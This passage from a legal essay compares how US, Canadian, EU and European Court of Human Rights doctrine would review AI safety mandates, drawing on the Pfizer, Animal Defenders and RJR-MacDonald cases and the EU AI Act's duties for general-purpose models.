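Under the precautionary principle, EU law also lets officials act before science has settled whether a danger is real. *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) explains the principle's limits. Farmers used to add virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to speed growth. In 1998, the EU withdrew approval because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

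The EU's lower court upheld the ban. It held that officials may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but may act on incomplete evidence if the available science adequately supports the existence of the risk. Officials must first get as thorough an expert assessment as the circumstances allow. If they reject the experts' advice, they need scientific reasons of at least equal quality. The regulation also required the European Commission to review the ban by the end of 2000, much as a sunset clause would.

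This approach makes it harder for a government to justify whatever restriction it wants by imagining a large enough disaster. It sets a minimum standard of evidence, though not a minimum probability. Tests showing that a model can help design a pathogen would probably meet the standard, but a philosophical argument that some future model might be dangerous probably would not. However, Pfizer was selling a feed additive, and a court would likely require stronger evidence before letting officials restrict speech.

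### General bans in Strasbourg

In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a European Court of Human Rights case, a campaign group wanted to run a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. British law banned paid political advertising on television and radio, including advertising by any group that mainly campaigned for changes in the law. The ban was meant to stop rich interests from dominating public debate. The group proposed a narrower ban that would let campaign groups advertise outside election periods.

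The judges upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. They said the central question for a general rule of this kind is whether the legislature stayed within its margin of appreciation, the discretion that the Strasbourg court leaves to national authorities. The question is not "whether less restrictive rules should have been adopted", and the state does not have to prove that it would miss its goal without the ban.

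The majority considered the group's proposal but thought that wealthy interests could set up campaign groups as fronts, and that officials who had to judge each advertiser would face lawsuits and accusations of bias. It also gave great weight to the care Parliament had taken. Several expert bodies had reviewed the ban, and Parliament had passed it without a dissenting vote.

Critics thought the court had made the state's task too easy. Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*, objects that treating the ban as a "general measure" let the majority apply a wide margin that was absent from two earlier cases on political advertising. Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the judgment controversial. Five of the dissenting judges, in an opinion reproduced by Lexploria, questioned why a limit on political speech should be easier to justify because it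 applies to everyone. This is a good question, because a general ban silences more people than an order against one speaker does. The majority's best answer is that a clear rule gives officials less power to favor causes they like.

### AI duties in the EU and Canada

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Releasing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties.

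These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, although models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but companies do not need official approval before releasing one.

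A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release, and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the act, which Parliament and the member states negotiated in 2026. The proposal would mainly delay the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, and it did not change the Article 55 duties.

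A developer can probably no longer challenge the act directly, because EU law allows only about two months after publication. But a company that the Commission fines could argue in its appeal that the duties violate the Charter. Its best argument might be that the Commission's 2021 proposal and impact assessment did not cover these duties, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. That is a weaker record than Britain had in *Animal Defenders*, but it may not matter much, because the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that legislators can do without an impact assessment if they have enough other information.

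Canada's closest equivalent was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27. Amendments the government proposed in 2023 would have required companies to assess and mitigate the risks of a general-purpose system before offering it. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

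If Canada returns to the idea, *RJR-MacDonald* suggests the government should first find out how well its 2023 voluntary code has worked. It already has some evidence about voluntary reporting. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had closed the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police.

### One mandate under each test

Suppose a law requires developers to assess a model's risks before release and reduce any serious ones. The table compares how each court would probably review the law if it limits speech.

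| | United States | Canada | EU | Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On the government | On the government | In practice, mostly on the challenger | On the government, within its margin |
| How well an alternative must work | Equally well under strict scrutiny | Well enough to achieve the goal in a real and substantial way | Equally well | Not the central question |
| Unclear evidence | Government loses under strict scrutiny | Government may win if it had a reasonable basis | Government may win if science adequately supports the danger | Depends largely on the legislature's care |
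| Open balancing of benefits and burdens | Not under strict scrutiny | Yes, as the final step | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to test | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Duty to block dangerous answers | Doubtful | Probably valid if narrow | Probably valid if the filter is accurate | Probably valid if narrow |

The rules can produce different results on the same facts. Suppose the mandate would prevent 90 percent of a harm, and a milder measure would prevent 80 percent while burdening half as much speech. If the government can prove those figures, it should win under American strict scrutiny, because the alternative is less effective. It should also pass the necessity step at the EU Court of Justice. In Canada it could lose, because a judge might decide that preventing 80 percent of the harm achieves the goal in a real and substantial way.

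Now suppose nobody knows whether the milder measure would prevent 60 percent of the harm or 95 percent. Under strict scrutiny, the American government loses because it can't prove that the milder measure is worse. A Canadian government could win by showing a reasonable basis for its choice, as Quebec did, though Iacobucci's opinion suggests it would lose if it had banned a form of expression completely. The EU would probably win. Frontier AI cases are likely to be closer to this second example, so deference to the legislature will usually matter more than the exact definition of an alternative.

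Open balancing can also work against a government. Suppose a mandate delays every new model by a year and prevents only slightly more harm than the next best measure. On a literal reading of strict scrutiny, the mandate survives if the interest is compelling and nothing milder works as well. A Canadian judge could still strike it down at the last step because the small gain does not justify the delay. In the second tobacco case, McLachlin gave this reason for keeping that step.

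Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech in all these systems, but courts disagree about how much less. The dissenters in *RJR-MacDonald* thought tobacco advertising deserved very little protection because companies advertise for profit. McLachlin replied that booksellers and newspapers also seek profits. In 2007, she said that advertising has little value when it draws people into a harmful addiction, but that scientific research is valuable even if a tobacco company pays for it. A company's safety report might therefore get modest protection in Canada, while a model's answer to a biology student could get much more.

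Courts also differ in how readily they keep a challenged law in force. The U.S. Supreme Court's approach in *Ashcroft* makes it fairly easy to block a content-based law before trial. Canadian judges presume at that stage that a law serves the public interest, and they can leave an invalid law in force while the legislature rewrites it. Iacobucci wanted to give Parliament a year to replace the tobacco ban. In the EU, a challenged law stays in force unless a judge suspends it, and Pfizer failed to obtain a suspension. If the harm a mandate is meant to prevent is irreversible, keeping the mandate in force during years of litigation could matter as much as the final judgment.

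Canadian legislatures can also use section 33 of the Charter to declare that a law operates despite certain rights, including freedom of expression, for up to five years at a time. Quebec had used this power to protect its advertising law, but the declaration expired in 1987, before the court decided *Irwin Toy*.
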